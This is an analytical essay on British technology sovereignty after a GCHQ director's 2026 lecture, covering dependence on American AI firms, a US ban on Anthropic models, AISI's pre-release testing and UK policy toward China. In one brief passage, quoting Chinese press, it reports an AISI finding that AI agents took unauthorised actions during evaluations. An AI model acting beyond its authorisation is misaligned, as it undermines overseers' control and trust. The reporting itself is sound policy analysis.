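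Mao has a point about the forecast. The NCSC says it combines classified intelligence with other sources, and the public can't see how much of the judgement about China's intent rests on each. But any forecast of behaviour in 2028 is partly speculative, and the NCSC labelled its uncertainty. Her charge is much weaker against the wider claim that China has capable state hackers. The Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon advisories include technical details that other network owners can look for, and the i-Soon files came from inside a Chinese company.

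The other Chinese argument is that the West is worse. *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, quotes Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy. He said Western countries had "spared no effort" in turning AI into a weapon and wanted to deny others the means to deter them. The article cites a June Financial Times report that Anthropic had engineers inside the US National Security Agency, GCHQ's American counterpart, helping it deploy the Mythos model for offensive operations. It was unclear whether the engineers were helping with active operations. The article also cites a finding by Britain's AISI that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions during tests.

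Xiao is probably right that the West leads in the AI itself, and American intelligence agencies probably use it. The test incidents are weaker evidence because they involved models misbehaving during evaluations, not governments carrying out attacks.

None of this contradicts the NCSC. Its job is to assess threats to Britain, so "best positioned" presumably compares China only with other hostile states. China can be behind America in AI and still be the most capable state that might attack British infrastructure. The argument is more relevant to Keast-Butler's "narrowing window". If American agencies are already using the strongest models for hacking, the allies' lead includes a lead in offence, which she did not mention when she spoke of staying ahead.

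### Intelligence and military capabilities

The Salt Typhoon campaign is also some of the best public evidence for the "intelligence" part of Keast-Butler's claim, because call records show who talks to whom and when. IANS's *China, AI reshape post-9/11 threat landscape, US security experts warn* reports that Seth Jones, a national security expert, told a US congressional committee in July 2026 that China was expanding its collection overseas, with signals intelligence sites in Cuba and ground facilities in Argentina. These sites are evidence of China's reach, but outsiders can rarely tell what a foreign agency has learned from such sites.

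On the military side, the US intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment in March 2026 called China "the most capable competitor" in AI. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) reports that China is quickly deploying autonomous drones and building swarms into its military doctrine. It argues that a lead of a few months in AI models means little to armed forces, which take years to absorb new technology. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and nobody has seen how well its newest systems work against a capable enemy.

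## What part of the lead is Britain's own, and what is its plan to keep it?

Britain contributes researchers, chip designs, cryptography and skill in testing AI to the allied lead Keast-Butler described. American companies own the leading public models and most of the computers that run them. Since June 2025 the government has committed a few billion pounds to changing this and to protecting the country. The money may preserve some British specialities, but it is far too little to create a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic.

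### What Britain contributes

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, where Demis Hassabis and two partners founded DeepMind in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and has paid for its computing since then. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* says Britain is "not home to any major AI developers", which is true of ownership but misleading about where the work happens. Google's purchase kept a large group of leading researchers in Britain, but Google decides who may use Gemini and has to obey American export law.

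The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, is more clearly British. It often tests frontier models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* calls it the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates such models. Testing doesn't make models more capable, so AISI adds little to the lead itself. But it tells ministers and GCHQ early what the models can do, which other governments also want to know.

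The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) names two main strengths in chips. One is Arm, the Cambridge company whose designs are in many of the most advanced AI chips, although the Japanese group SoftBank took it over in 2016 and its shares trade in New York. The other is CHERI, a way of building security into processors. Many hacks work by making a program read or write memory it should not touch. CHERI attaches limits to each memory address a program uses, and the processor blocks any access outside them. Cambridge University developed CHERI with SRI International, a Californian institute, and with American military funding, although the plan calls it "UK-developed".

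GCHQ's speciality is cryptography. In ThePrint's text of the lecture, Keast-Butler said it "keeps our fighter jets in the air" and secures the nuclear deterrent. She was also proud that GCHQ had pioneered public key cryptography in the 1970s. Older ciphers require two people to have the same secret key, which they must first exchange safely. Public key cryptography instead gives each person a public key that anyone can use to lock a message to them, and a private key that only they can use to open it. This lets strangers communicate securely without having met.

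James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997. By then Americans had independently discovered the same ideas, published them and built an industry on them. Britain was several years ahead in the science but got very little of the business, so the example is less encouraging than it sounded in the lecture.

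### What Britain lacks

Britain's biggest shortage is computing power. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said at RUSI in April 2026 that five companies controlled 70% of the world's AI computing power, up from around 60% a year earlier. None of the five is British. She used the figure in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (2026) to argue that the country needed "greater control".

Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's best-known public AI supercomputer, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. That is less than 0.04% of the 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in January 2026. The government wants to expand public capacity twentyfold by 2030. Twenty machines of Isambard-AI's size would have about 109,000 chips, which is less than 1% of the January 2026 world total, and that total is growing.

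Private investment is larger. The Hardware Plan says companies have confirmed £28 billion (roughly $38 billion) for British data centres. That is about 5% of what Goldman Sachs expected the five largest American cloud companies to invest in 2026 alone. Some of the promised American money may not arrive. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) said in July that the Tech Prosperity Deal, which had been promoted as bringing £150 billion of future investment to Britain, was reportedly on hold.

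British organisations also rent much of their computing from American companies. Amazon and Microsoft control up to 80% of the British cloud market, according to New Statesman's *Who owns the future?* (2026). It also cites the competition regulator's finding that customers overpay by at least £500 million a year because of restrictive licences. Only one of the government's 12 key technology suppliers is based in the UK, according to a headline on the same page as techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026).

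### Agency, ability and agility

Keast-Butler did not explain the three words in her definition of technology sovereignty, "agency, ability and agility". Agency is presumably the freedom to choose, ability the skills and equipment to act on a choice, and agility the capacity to change course when a supplier fails. A country could have all three and still buy most of its technology abroad, as she accepted.

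Her conditions were that Britain manage its supply chains, dependencies and data carefully, have "assured access" to its data, and know whom it is trusting for the integrity of its technology. Kendall had made a similar argument a month before. In DSIT's summary of her speech, *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, she rejected isolation and said sovereignty meant fewer over-dependencies and more leverage. She said Britain should do a few things so well that other countries could never exclude it.

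#### The June ban

A serious test came sixteen days after the lecture, when the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order, issued late on Friday 12 June 2026, covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-American staff. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to respond. It couldn't easily separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

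Washington said it acted because someone had found a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the weakness minor, and more than 80 cyber security leaders signed a letter supporting the company (Computer Weekly, *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*). Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Anthropic restored access on 30 June, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with the company to ensure "alignment" with American interests, according to a later Fortune (2026) report.

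The ban did little practical damage. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days, and Anthropic was already restricting Mythos 5 to selected organisations, according to Key (2026) in *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*. She warned that repeated bans would leave British companies a step behind American competitors and could draw skilled people to the United States. By August ministers had ordered an urgent estimate of what losing access to new American models would cost the economy, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*.

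Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, found the episode somewhat encouraging, Fakti reported, because Anthropic could not cut off foreigners without also cutting off Americans. A ban that hurts American customers is harder to keep up. But it is much easier to exclude only foreigners when a model is limited to a short list of organisations. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it gave access only to organisations in the United States.

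Britain did badly in June on agency, one of Keast-Butler's three words, because its government could only ask. It did better on agility, another of the three, because users could go back to older models, switch to another company's, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where nobody can withdraw it. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an organisation that wanted a strong model the US government couldn't withdraw would probably have to use one of those.

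#### AISI loses a model and gets others back

In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that it had not received Mythos 5.1. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

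On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that Britain had secured access to the latest models and that AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He partly credited a summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed" about that.

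AISI's expertise gave Britain influence but did not guarantee its inclusion. The institute is probably the best example of the specialised strength that Kendall thought would protect Britain from being cut out, yet Washington excluded it from one important test. British diplomacy then seems to have worked within weeks.

#### Trident and the cloud

Key compares Britain's position in AI with Trident, its nuclear missile system, which depends heavily on American technical support. But Trident leaves Britain less exposed. Britain draws its missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy, but it builds its own warheads, and its submarines can fire without American permission. If Washington withdrew its support, the system would decay over months or years, whereas Anthropic's models stopped working in an evening.

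Keast-Butler asked for assured access to data, which is a different problem from access to models. Computer Weekly reported in January that the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, had warned that American authorities can demand data stored in the UK by Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, because those services are bound by American law. GCHQ's cryptography helps with this. If a British hospital encrypts its files and keeps the keys, an American company ordered to hand over the files can provide only scrambled text.

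Encryption can't keep a service running, because a company that shuts down an account locks out the customer, whoever holds the keys. Encryption is also less useful for AI, because a model normally has to read a document unencrypted to work on it. Assured access therefore requires a second copy of the data somewhere else and a second supplier ready to take over, and both cost money every year whether or not anyone needs them.

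### Does sovereignty require ownership?

The New Statesman article argues for ownership by comparing AI models to water and energy, which the author thinks Britain has let private owners run for profit at the public's expense. Foreign ownership adds the risk of being cut off, and it sends the profits abroad. Americans can at least debate whether the public should own part of their AI companies, as Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, but Britain has no such companies.

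The author's organisation, The New Contract, used freedom of information requests to investigate the government's Sovereign AI Fund. It found that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were American-owned, and that the government had set no conditions to stop companies moving abroad or selling themselves to a large technology company. In June Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, said that the Sovereign AI Unit, which runs the fund, had made three equity investments and given six companies computing time, so the American-owned share may have been only three or four firms. The lack of conditions is the more serious finding, since DeepMind was sold abroad.

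Industry makes a similar argument. The trade body UKAI warned that Britain risked "becoming a vassal state" (ITPro, *Autumn Budget 2026*, 2026). In September, British technology bosses asked for more than £20 billion for sovereign AI infrastructure (Koopman, *'Resilience or reliance'*, 2026). Both groups would gain from such spending. The government's independent science advisers, who have less to gain, also warned in October that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. They recommended keeping access to the best foreign systems while exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, start-ups and public services (CNA, *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*).

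The main objection is cost. The £20 billion would be almost a quarter of the government's entire £86 billion research and development package for the spending review period (Kendall, 2025, letter to MPs). The five largest American cloud companies were expected to invest £20 billion about every 13 days in 2026. That sum could buy useful data centres, but a British company would need many times more to compete at the frontier for long.

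A British-owned developer would probably still depend on Washington, because it would train its models on Nvidia chips, which American export law covers just as it covers Anthropic's models. To end that dependence, Britain would need its own chips, but the Hardware Plan says the UK "will not seek to replicate every part of global supply chains".

Canada has a smaller economy than Britain but has gone further towards ownership. It plans 500 megawatts of sovereign computing capacity and an equity investment of up to C$1.6 billion in the Canadian AI company Cohere, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). The planned stake alone is larger than Britain's Sovereign AI Fund. Cohere does not make one of the leading models, but it gives Canada a domestic supplier for work that doesn't need one.

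Britain probably can't afford to own a frontier developer, but it could afford a good fallback. The state could run an open-weight model on public computers in Britain for essential services, and attach conditions when it invests in companies. These measures wouldn't keep Britain at the front, but they would reduce the harm from another ban. The strongest argument for ownership is about who gets the profits and skilled jobs, which Keast-Butler's definition barely covers.

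### What the 2025 strategies promised

The Strategic Defence Review of 2 June 2025 called for the armed forces to have a "digital targeting web" by 2027. This would connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that details of a target found by a drone, for example, could go straight to whichever ship, aircraft or gun was best placed to hit it. The government promised £1 billion for the web and said at least 10% of the equipment budget would go on novel technologies.

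The National Security Strategy followed on 24 June. One of its three main aims was to build sovereign capabilities and develop fields in which Britain could outdo larger rivals. It also committed the country to spending 5% of GDP on national security by 2035, with 3.5% for defence and 1.5% for wider resilience. Most of the detailed technology policy is in other documents.

The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is the closest Britain has to a plan for keeping its lead, because it aims to make the country "an AI maker, not an AI taker". The June 2025 spending review gave it £2 billion, including £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. A progress report a year later, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, described £2 billion as the commitment to expand computing capacity. The two figures probably overlap heavily, so adding them would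 overstate the investment.

The Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI companies. BusinessCloud reported in November 2025 that the venture capitalist James Wise would chair it. The unit invests in companies, offers them time on public supercomputers and helps them win government customers. In one £100 million UK government competition, the state becomes an early buyer of products that are past the research stage but have no proven customer yet.

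The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, would extend existing cyber security rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and suppliers whose failure could disrupt essential services. In her letter to MPs, Kendall said the government would judge the law by reviewing it after it takes effect and by monitoring the number and cost of attacks. The attack figures will be hard to interpret, because AI may increase the number of attacks even if the law works.

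### What Starmer and Burnham added in 2026

Starmer's government published the AI Hardware Plan on 8 June 2026, four days before the American ban. It promises £1.1 billion of public and private money, of which £750 million is for one supercomputer, including £400 million for specialised chips. The government promises to buy £150 million of new chips that run AI models efficiently, which gives British designers a customer before they have a finished product. Foreign companies will also have a part in the plan. Playground Global, an American investment firm, will run a new hardware fund with up to £150 million from the British Business Bank.

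Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July. On 24 July he set up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, brought Narayan into Cabinet meetings and moved AISI to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). In early December he announced an AI Cabinet committee that he will chair and offered AISI's expertise to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

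His chancellor, John Healey, provided the money in October. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for protection against biological threats, £120 million more for AISI, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and £60 million for the planned AI-run national cyber defence. The Budget also created a £40 million National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

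The table shows what each plan mainly addresses and how much of it the government had visibly delivered.

| Plan | Mainly addresses | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Defence Review, June 2025 | The lead, in military use of technology | The targeting web isn't due until 2027. Chatham House says the follow-up investment plan sets no clear path to Britain's spending targets |
| National Security Strategy, June 2025 | All three, in general terms | Its main spending target is for 2035 |
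| AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | The lead and the dependence | Five data centre zones designated and Isambard-AI running by January 2026 (UK government) |
| Sovereign AI Unit, up to £500 million | The dependence | Three equity investments and computing time for six companies by June 2026 (Reeves) |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, November 2025 | The defences | Too early to measure its effect on attacks |
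| AI Hardware Plan, June 2026 | The dependence | The first chip contracts were due in summer 2026 (UK government) |
| Budget, October 2026 | Mostly the defences | Funding announced, with most of the new bodies still to be built |

techUK adds up the October package to more than £700 million. About 60% is for security and 20% for sovereign AI, which techUK calls "modest by global AI investment standards". At the rate Goldman Sachs expected, the five American cloud companies would invest the whole sum in about 11 hours. It makes more sense as spending on defences. AISI and the NCSC are already strong, and a modest sum can pay for many more testers and engineers.

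Healey also offered data centres faster connections to the electricity grid if they meet conditions on jobs, water and local investment. He wants sensitive data from public services and the armed forces to stay in Britain, according to CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*. Keast-Butler had rejected shutting out foreign IT as a way to keep data at home, but Healey isn't shutting out foreign companies, so their positions are compatible. However, an American-owned data centre in Kent is still subject to American law.

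The new AI Biosecurity Lab has the same weakness. The Treasury is putting £100 million into it, and OpenAI and Anthropic are providing up to £200 million in credits to use their models. If Washington repeated its June order, the lab, one of the Budget's main security projects, could lose the tools it was designed around.

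## How does the warning fit British policy towards China?

Britain's plans for its own technology deal mostly with its dependence on America. The government's two aims towards China in May 2026 were more trade and better protection against spying and interference. Keast-Butler's warning about staying ahead is about competing with China, on which the government had much less to say. On 30 June the trade minister, Sir Chris Bryant, told MPs that the official slogan on China now had only two parts, cooperating and challenging, and that he would like to add "compete", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

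### Engagement, with exceptions

Keir Starmer's government came to office in 2024 promising a consistent, long-term approach to China after years of poor relations. In January 2026 he became the first British prime minister to visit China in eight years. Nearly 60 business and cultural organisations went with him, according to Global Times' *UK parliamentary committee seeks China trade curbs, tariff preparations*. The visit led to visa-free trips of up to 30 days for British travellers and to talks on trade in services such as finance. The two countries trade about £140 billion of goods and services a year, roughly 7% of Britain's total trade.

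In the same month ministers approved China's plan for a new embassy at the old Royal Mint, near the Tower of London, despite fears that it would become a base for spying. It will be China's largest embassy in Europe. Keast-Butler and MI5's Ken McCallum advised ministers on the decision in a joint letter, saying that nobody could remove every risk from the site but that the planned protections were proportionate.

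Starmer's government also rejected Chinese investment. In March, after years of negotiation, it blocked the Chinese company Ming Yang from building a £1.5 billion wind turbine factory in Scotland, citing unspecified security grounds.

The government was less decisive about a register of people working for foreign states. When the scheme began in July 2025, ministers put Russia and Iran in its stricter "enhanced tier" but left China out. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee accused the government of "dragging its heels" over whether to include China, according to The Week's *Is Keir Starmer being hoodwinked by China?*. British law therefore already treated Russia more harshly than China when Keast-Butler spoke.

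### The China audit

The government's main attempt to work out a policy was the China audit, a review across all departments. David Lammy, then foreign secretary, presented its results to the Commons on 24 June 2025. He called Chinese power "an inescapable fact" and said refusing to engage was "no choice at all", according to the Foreign Office's *China audit* (2025). Much of the work was highly classified, so he gave only a broad summary.

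The audit described threats ranging from espionage and cyberattacks to the repression of Hong Kongers in Britain, and stressed how much Beijing was helping Russia. Lammy announced £600 million for the intelligence services. He also promised to consult on updating the list of 17 sensitive areas of the economy covered by the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers.

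Lammy said that China had pursued "relentless innovation in electric vehicles, AI and even space travel", but he did not say who was ahead in any of these fields or whether the gap was closing. The public has not seen any assessment in the audit that supports the claim of a narrowing window.

People also disagree about whether the audit is finished. Nation.Cymru's *UK Government is 'making up China policy as it goes'* gives June 2025 as its completion date, but the Commons business committee complained in November 2026 that ministers had never finalised it. Lammy had called it "less a single act, than an ongoing exercise", which fits both accounts and makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for its result.

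Chatham House's *Is China friend or foe to the UK?* (2025) suggested that Labour ministers may have kept quiet for fear of how Beijing and Washington would react, and noted that Germany had published a far more detailed China strategy. The previous Conservative government also refused, in March 2024, to publish a version of its strategy, saying that full disclosure was not in Britain's interests, according to The Independent's *Government causing 'state of uncertainty' on dealings with China, MPs warn*.

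The Chinese embassy objected to the summary the next day, calling the accusations of spying, hacking and repression "entirely fabricated, malicious slander", according to China Daily's *China firmly opposes Britain's statement on 'China Audit'* (2025).

### One spying case collapses and another succeeds

The government's choice of words about China became a legal problem in September 2025. Prosecutors had charged Christopher Cash, a former parliamentary researcher, and Christopher Berry, a teacher, under the Official Secrets Act of 1911 with passing information to China, which both men denied. The Act punishes passing on material that is useful to an "enemy". A court had ruled in 2024 that an enemy could be any country posing a threat to national security at the time of the offence.

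Prosecutors dropped the case weeks before the trial. The director of public prosecutions said the government's witness statements did not describe China as such a threat. Ministers replied that the witness could only describe the policy of the Conservative government in power at the time of the alleged offences.

The National Security Act 2023 had already replaced the 1911 law for later offences. It refers to a "foreign power", so prosecutors no longer have to prove China is an enemy. In May 2026 they won convictions under the Act against two men who had helped the Hong Kong authorities. The men had run a shadow policing operation in Britain and spied on dissidents, according to HeadTopics' *UK Government China Policy Criticized for National Security Risks*.

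On 8 May, nineteen days before the lecture, the Foreign Office summoned the Chinese ambassador. According to its press release (2026), it told him that Britain would not tolerate attempts to "intimidate, harass or harm" people in the country.

### Did Keast-Butler go easy on China?

The day after the lecture, the Washington Examiner's *British GCHQ spy chief appeases China's aggression* (2026) accused Keast-Butler of condemning Russia while giving China "a pass". It blamed pressure from Starmer's government, which it described as afraid of losing Chinese investment, and predicted that her tone would worry American intelligence officials.

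The speech did treat Russia and China differently. In ThePrint's text of the lecture, Keast-Butler said "Russia" or "Russian" eight times and "Putin" once, and "China" or "Chinese" five times. These totals understate the difference, because her main passage on Russia runs to about 150 words and covers attacks on infrastructure and democratic processes, smuggling, sabotage and attempted assassinations. Her five remarks on China are scattered through the speech and total about 60 words. She used the word "aggression" three times, always about Russia, as the Examiner noted.

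She accused China of hostile activity only once, in the phrase "widespread cyber operations". The writer quoted the phrase but wanted her to add that these operations were far larger than any other country's and aimed to steal British trade and technology secrets. That criticism is fair, because the speech was about keeping a technological lead and a country can lose its lead through theft.

He was less fair about technology sovereignty. He read her remark that it need not mean "made in the UK" as a conciliatory gesture towards Chinese suppliers. But Britain relies on American companies for most of its cloud computing and its leading AI models, so the remark applies at least as much to them. She also attached conditions, including trust in the supplier. Fleming had said much the same in 2021, in a lecture full of warnings about China.

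The writer cited no document or official for his claim of government pressure. He inferred it from the embassy, the failed prosecution, and a softer tone on China from McCallum after Starmer took office. McCallum did say in October 2024 that trade with China supported British growth, but a year later, under the same prime minister, he told reporters that Chinese state actors posed a threat every day.

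Several other things count against the theory. In April, the NCSC's Richard Horne, who reports to Keast-Butler, had already called the sophistication of China's agencies "eye-watering". Ministers who wanted GCHQ to keep quiet about China would have had to overlook both the NCSC, its most public branch, and the advance extracts, which put a slightly sharper sentence on China in the press before Keast-Butler spoke. She also made no offer to cooperate with China, though a government trying to please Beijing would presumably have wanted one.

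A weaker version of the theory is more plausible, which is that GCHQ directors tend to speak the language of the government they serve. When Keast-Butler called China "the epoch-defining challenge" in May 2024, the phrase came from the Conservative government's 2023 foreign policy review. Labour's defence review used "sophisticated and persistent challenge" instead, and in 2026 she also called China's capabilities "sophisticated". Civil servants can adopt a government's language without being told to. Russia was also fighting a war in Europe and, by her account, organising sabotage there, so an honest speech about threats in 2026 would probably have spent longer on Russia under any government.

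### Warnings and diplomacy after the lecture

Beijing seems not to have responded publicly to the speech. The next day, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, took questions on Brazil, North Korea, Japan's new intelligence bureau and European tariffs, but none on GCHQ, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on May 28, 2026* (2026). The Reuters report reposted by HeadTopics as *Britain at a moment of consequence amid hybrid attacks, spy chief warns* (2026) noted that China routinely denies cyberattacks, but it quoted no Chinese reply to the speech.

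China answered other British statements within a day or so. About a week after the lecture, the Five Eyes security agencies warned that Chinese spies were using online job platforms to recruit people with access to sensitive information. Global Times reported the Chinese embassy's response in *Chinese embassy spokesperson strongly condemns UK intelligence agency* (2026). On 30 September MI5 issued an alert about Chinese funding of research, and AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) covered both the alert and China's denial. McCallum gave his annual threat update on 13 October, and Global Times reported the embassy's reply in *Chinese embassy rejects MI5 head's claims* (2026).

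| British statement | Main point about China | Chinese reply |
|---|---|---|
| Keast-Butler's lecture, 27 May | A tech superpower with widespread cyber operations | None known |
| Five Eyes warning, June | Spies recruiting through job sites | "Thief crying catch thief" (Global Times) |
| MI5 alert, 30 September | Intelligence service funding research by British academics | "Imaginary and purely fabricated", with a formal protest (AsiaOne) |
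| MI5 threat update, 13 October | Espionage against Britain | "Completely fabricated" (Global Times) |

The NCSC's November review, which put China first among cyber threats to Britain, also drew a denial the next day. The pattern suggests that Beijing responds to accusations of spying, and Keast-Butler made hardly any. The Chinese government might be happy with the description "tech superpower". This supports the Examiner's point about her tone, though it is no evidence of who chose it. MI5 kept up its accusations under both Starmer and Burnham, which makes it hard to argue that the government had silenced its agencies.

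Britain continued its diplomacy with China at the same time. British and Chinese ministers held a trade commission in London in July. In a call on 8 September, Burnham and President Xi Jinping affirmed their commitment to a "long-term and consistent comprehensive strategic partnership", according to the Prime Minister's Office (*PM call with President Xi of China*, 2026). Burnham raised domestic security, Hong Kong, human rights and the war in Ukraine. The British summary does not mention technology.

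A week later a Foreign Office minister set out the policy in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *China* (2026). The minister said Britain was cooperating with China on climate, development, health and trade while "acting firmly" to protect its security, economic resilience and values. The answer did not mention competition, which Bryant's slogan had also left out, or AI safety, which Keast-Butler had listed in 2024 as a subject for cooperation.

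Some people in China think the warnings matter little. Li Guanjie, a researcher at Shanghai International Studies University, said that MI5's statements did not fully represent the government's position, according to Global Times' *IPAC audit exaggerates differences between countries to criticize UK's China policy*. He saw Burnham as continuing Starmer's pragmatic approach. If Chinese officials agree, British intelligence chiefs can speak freely without much damage to trade talks, but their warnings will also do little to deter China.

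### Chinese money in British research

The September alert is the MI5 publication from 2026 most relevant to the West's narrowing technological lead. MI5 said more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects funded by the China General Technology Research Institute. It said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, and existed mainly to fund research that would make the ministry better at spying.

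The projects covered AI, cyber security, covert communications and steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a photograph. The alert was the first that MI5 had published on its own.

Academics publish most of their work, so China could read much of it for free, but whoever funds a project can choose what it studies. An intelligence service that needs a better way to hide messages can have leading experts work on that problem, see the results early and get to know the researchers. Some of the resulting skill never appears in a paper. MI5 did not say how much the ministry had gained, and it published little of the evidence behind its conclusion, so outsiders can't tell whether the projects improved Chinese capabilities.

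MI5 accepted that many of the academics had acted in good faith, but warned that anyone who continued would risk prosecution under the National Security Act. The Act covers people who ought reasonably to know that they may be helping a foreign intelligence service, and it is hard to claim ignorance after a public alert. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote to the heads of all British universities asking them to end any relationship with the institute.

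This remedy is narrow because it names only one funder, which could close and reopen under another name, and leaves universities to guess which other partners are a problem. It also came after the work was done. Chatham House's *How the UK should protect its science and tech research* (2026), published two weeks earlier, had called for a more systematic approach, because the openness that British universities thrive on also exposes their knowledge to theft and misuse.

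### Red, amber and green zones

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, had been asking for a more systematic approach to the whole relationship with China. After Starmer returned from Beijing, Byrne told the Commons that Britain needed a published strategy to explain "what is off limits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd February 2026* (2026).

His Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its own proposal, *China and the UK economy* (2026), on 2 November. The committee found that the government had "no operational China framework". Ministers had set priorities, such as growth and security, but had not turned them into rules that a company or an official could apply. The committee described their decisions as reactive, inconsistent and opaque, citing the Ming Yang factory and the emergency takeover of British Steel from its Chinese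 owners. It argued that a tendency to "prioritise diplomatic politeness" had left the country with risks that nobody had measured.

It proposed sorting economic activity into zones:

| Zone | What belongs in it | Chinese trade and investment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | A few capabilities that Britain must keep for itself or develop with allies | Banned |
| Amber | Activity whose risks Britain can reduce | Allowed with safeguards |
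| Green | Low-risk activity | Allowed and encouraged |

This resembles Fleming's 2021 proposal to sort technologies into three groups. The committee also wanted more funding for research security, a ban on high-risk connected devices in critical national infrastructure, and tariffs ready for use if China kept subsidising its exporters unfairly.

At the hearing in June, Bryant had explained the government's objections to a traffic-light system. It "might be useful, but it might be unachievable", he said, because companies could rely on a rating that was six months out of date. He also didn't want to publicise some of the areas that worried ministers most, according to another transcript of the session, Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026). Kate Joseph, a senior trade official, added that two investments in the same sector could carry very different risks, so it made more sense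 to judge each separately. Asked whether Britain had one China strategy or several, Bryant said it had "a single strategy" but "lots of tactics".

His worry about secrecy is reasonable for a few items, but the government already publishes a lot. The 17 sensitive areas in the investment law include AI, quantum technology and computer hardware. Bryant told MPs that officials had sorted the 4,482 types of goods Britain bought from China and found that 911 were critical and 3,380 had vulnerable supplies. A new supply chain centre had published 36 categories of critical inputs. Byrne said this was starting to look like the Foreign Office's travel advice, and Bryant agreed that the "pillars" were there.

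Joseph's point is stronger. A red zone for "AI" would cover both a student's chatbot and a system for guiding missiles. Useful zones would have to be narrow, and officials would have to keep redrawing them as technology changed. Even so, companies would apparently rather have an imperfect list. City AM's *Three things business needs from a UK China strategy* argued in January that firms can work with clear red lines but cannot plan around ambiguity. Byrne told Bryant that some companies were giving up safe opportunities because they couldn't guess what ministers would think.

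Li Guanjie found a contradiction in the committee's report, which calls for tougher restrictions but accepts that Britain cannot cut economic ties with China. The committee's answer is the zones, under which Britain would ban a few things and trade freely in the rest. The main difficulty is agreeing on what to ban.

The government rejected the report's conclusions, according to HeadTopics. UA.News' *House of Commons committee criticizes Britain's strategy toward China*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reported that Downing Street had not ruled out one of the report's ideas, tariffs on Chinese electric cars. Ministers have until 2 January 2027 to reply formally.

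### Can Britain act on a narrowing window without a list?

The warning can fit British policy to some extent. Britain can pay for chips, testers and cyber defences without making any decision about China. The restrictions that hold China back most are American and Dutch ones on AI chips and the machines that make them, and Britain gains from these whatever its own policy is. Deciding case by case also works when somebody has to ask permission. A Chinese company that wants to buy a British chip designer in one of the 17 areas must notify the government, and officials can then study that company and that design.

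It works badly when people don't have to ask anyone before they act. A professor who accepts a research grant, or an engineer who answers an advertisement for a well-paid consultant, usually decides alone. The academics in MI5's alert did not know there was anything to ask about. People like them can follow only the policy they have read, and guidance on particular technologies would reach them before the work began instead of afterwards.

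Even the committee's red zone would only partly provide this, because it mainly concerns what China may sell to Britain or own there. Ming Yang's factory would have brought Chinese turbine technology to Scotland, so blocking it may have reduced Britain's dependence on China but did nothing to preserve a British lead. The committee deals separately with what Britain should stop China from learning, under research security and the transfer of sensitive technology.

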